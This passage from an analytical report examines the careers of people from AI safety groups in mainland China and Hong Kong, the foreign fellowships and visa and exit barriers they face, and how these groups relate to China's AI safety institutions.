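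Her colleague Yawen Duan earned a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge and managed safety research at Concordia, where he led work with Shanghai AI Lab on a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. He has since joined the Safe AI Forum and begun a doctorate at Oxford, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Yawen Duan*. He still works on cooperation with China.

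Very few people worked on coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance when the groups began. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 100 people worldwide did so full-time in 2021. The figure is rough, because 80,000 Hours guessed at the number of people in AI governance and assumed that fewer than a tenth of them worked on China.

Ordinary careers are probably the most common outcome and certainly the worst documented. They appear in the record mainly when someone later moved into AI safety, as Tse did after years in banking, or does AI safety work alongside a job, as the volunteers who run AI Safety Hong Kong do. A list of AI safety jobs would therefore miss anyone who has left the field professionally but still keeps a group going.

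### What the fellowships ask for

Several foreign programmes want people who know China, and pay them well. Whether someone in Shanghai can accept is another matter.

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months in Berkeley or London. Applicants first choose broad research areas and then apply to particular mentors. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* describes a stream mentored by Yawen Duan. A fellow might work out how Chinese and Western institutions could recognise each other's safety tests, or what they should tell each other after a serious AI accident. The mentor offers a shortlist in the first week, and the fellow chooses a project in the second.

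The stream's selection criteria are technical literacy, at least one research project that the applicant scoped independently, and clear writing. They also include native or bilingual Chinese, familiarity with Chinese laboratories, and existing professional contacts among AI researchers in China or the West. Few people could meet all these criteria straight after a reading course, though someone who had spent two years at Concordia probably could. The stream is therefore better suited to helping people move within the field than to bringing in beginners.

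MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists pay of $1,600 a week for the 12 weeks from 19 January 2027, or $19,200 in all, plus travel, housing and weekday meals. Foreigners may apply, and MATS arranges J-1 exchange visas for Berkeley. It offers London to people who can't get an American visa but gives no visa support there, so that option is mostly limited to people who can already enter and work in Britain. MATS considers remote participation case by case, and the Safe AI Forum stream strongly prefers London or Berkeley. The previous round's announcement, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, encouraged policy professionals with a background in US-China relations to apply. Neither page gives the number of fellows from mainland China.

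The Oxford China Policy Lab researches the global risks of competition between the United States and China. Its three-month, part-time fellowship offers mentoring, a network of specialists and chances to publish, according to the listing *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*. Only current Oxford graduate students and Oxford-affiliated researchers can apply. Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung was a fellow while taking a master's degree in international relations at Oxford, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung*. A mainland student would first have to get into Oxford and pay for the degree. The China Oxford Scholarship Fund helps with funding through up to fifteen awards a year to Chinese citizens living in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, according to PhDportal's *China Oxford Scholarship Fund*.

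The largest award came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* offered tuition for five years, $10,000 for research expenses and, at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, $40,000 a year to live on. The institute also reimbursed shortlisted candidates for applying to as many as five doctoral programmes. The five winners the institute names were at universities in Britain, the United States and Denmark. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered its fellowships, and it has given no date for reopening.

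That pause also closed the option that best suited people in China. The institute's technical fellowship accepted applicants and host universities anywhere in the world and adjusted the stipend to local costs, according to My Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. On those terms, a doctoral student in Beijing could have applied without moving.

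GovAI's fellowship in Washington is effectively closed to most people on the mainland. It pays $21,000, but applicants must already have the right to work in the United States, according to Opportunities for Youth's *DC Fellowship 2025-26 by GovAI* (2026), and GovAI doesn't sponsor visas for it. These programmes rarely exclude Chinese citizens by name, but most are practical only for those who have already left the mainland or can leave.

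### Visas, screening and permission to leave

Since September 2020, Chinese students have needed security clearance from the British government for postgraduate study in AI and other subjects with possible military uses. This would apply to a machine learning student at Oxford, but probably not to an international relations student. American authorities have also looked more closely at Chinese researchers' backgrounds. 80,000 Hours, which describes these obstacles, adds that even visiting China might rule someone out of certain Western government jobs. In China, studying abroad for more than six months can disqualify people from some public posts, such as police work.

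A member's first employer can also limit their later work. Z.ai, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing laboratory BAAI are all under American trade restrictions. 80,000 Hours warns that former staff might find it harder to join sensitive projects with American partners, although the restrictions don't forbid anyone to work at these organisations. This matters for students worried about catastrophe because they might well choose BAAI, which has done more than most Chinese laboratories to promote international cooperation on safety.

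The newest barrier comes from China, where rules in force since 15 September 2026 let the government stop citizens from leaving if they break its controls on importing and exporting technology. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that citizens who do something illegal abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that the activities covered "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will only learn how China uses the rules from actual cases.

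*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) notes that the authorities had reportedly begun to restrict travel by senior AI engineers before that, for fear that Western companies would poach them. In late September the Korean news site iNews24, citing Bloomberg, reported that some founders and executives now also needed approval for their spouses and children to travel. China already limited travel by university researchers in some sensitive fields.

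The travel rules are unlikely to affect a student who has just finished a reading course, but they may matter later, so the order of career steps is important. A student can take a foreign fellowship and then join a Chinese company. Someone who joins the company first and does well there may need permission to attend a conference in Singapore, let alone spend three months in Berkeley. Chinese researchers abroad may also hesitate to return. However, the published cases concern senior people at companies, and no public report describes the rules stopping anyone because of work on AI safety.

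### A few good placements or a steady drain

These careers could be seen as a success for the groups. In a field of about 100 people, a group that produced one good founder did more than one would guess from its attendance figures. Concordia has since employed or trained others, and its staff have worked with leading Chinese laboratories and on international reports. On this view, it matters little if a fellowship closes after a year, as long as someone who took part goes on to do important work.

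The case that the groups placed people in AI safety rests almost entirely on Tse. But the Hong Kong group was a result of his interest in effective altruism, and he might have founded Concordia without the group. Showing that the groups placed people there would require finding members who would not have entered the field without a reading course. The closest recorded example from the mainland is the NYU Shanghai fellow who strongly considered a career in AI safety.

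EA Hong Kong could easily improve on this by asking the 107 people who had taken its Horizon Fellowship by late 2023 what they do now. MATS tracks its alumni and reports that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. That figure would be an unfair target for an introductory course, because MATS chooses people who are already close to doing research. Even if only 5 per cent of the Horizon participants, about five people, worked in the field, that would be a respectable result for a group that size.

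The groups may also have lost the people who could have run them. Arghya, an experienced organiser, stayed in the movement but left Shanghai for New York, planning to go back to organising among students there. Study abroad had already weakened the Shanghai group. The proposed clubs in international high schools would have had the same problem, since every member would be preparing to leave the country. AI Safety Hong Kong expects some of the people it trains to take jobs overseas.

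But a group can survive departures. EA Hong Kong, which a team had started, outlasted Tse's move to full-time work at Concordia. The NYU Shanghai fellowship depended much more on one student. If that difference explains what happened, the number of people who leave matters less than whether anyone who stays knows how to run the group. A chapter could prepare for departures at no cost by having two organisers from different years.

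Each reading rests on at most a couple of cases. The first fits Hong Kong reasonably well and the second fits NYU Shanghai, but there isn't enough public information to choose between them for the rest of the mainland. Both can also be true, since a member's move from Shanghai to a good job in Berkeley is a success for the movement even though the local group has lost that person.

### Did the groups produce China's AI safety institutions?

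No student society or EA chapter appears in a 2025 history of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with other governments' AI safety institutes. If the groups had placed people well, their influence might show in the association. The history, by Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, and is mostly about established scientists and former officials. It mentions Concordia once, as the employer of Kwan Yee Ng, who helped write an international report on AI safety.

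The main figures were well known long before anyone ran a fellowship in Shanghai. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. All three work at Tsinghua, and the association uses the university's address and telephone number. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI.

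Singer and colleagues trace the idea through official and scientific meetings. In 2021 a committee under Xue published ethical norms for the Ministry of Science and Technology, which called for keeping AI under human control. In 2023 Chinese and foreign scientists signed joint warnings about extreme risks. Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, where Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Various groups then seem to have competed for the role, until the association launched as a network of existing institutions.

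The effective altruism movement may still have helped from a distance. The BAAI panellists were responding to Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco organised one of the 2023 statements. But these are Western organisations talking to senior Chinese scientists. They didn't need a chapter at a university such as Fudan to do this, though they did need introductions, translators and people who understood both sides, which is work Concordia does.

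Concordia has limited links with the association's members. One member, Shanghai AI Lab, is its partner on the risk framework. Tse's committee seat is in the AI Industry Alliance, a separate body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The alliance has published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Tse's biography doesn't list any role in drafting them.

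Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the association appeared to have no budget, research teams or dedicated staff of its own, whereas Britain's institute had more than 100 people. Anyone who wants to do the association's work would have to join one of the institutions behind it.
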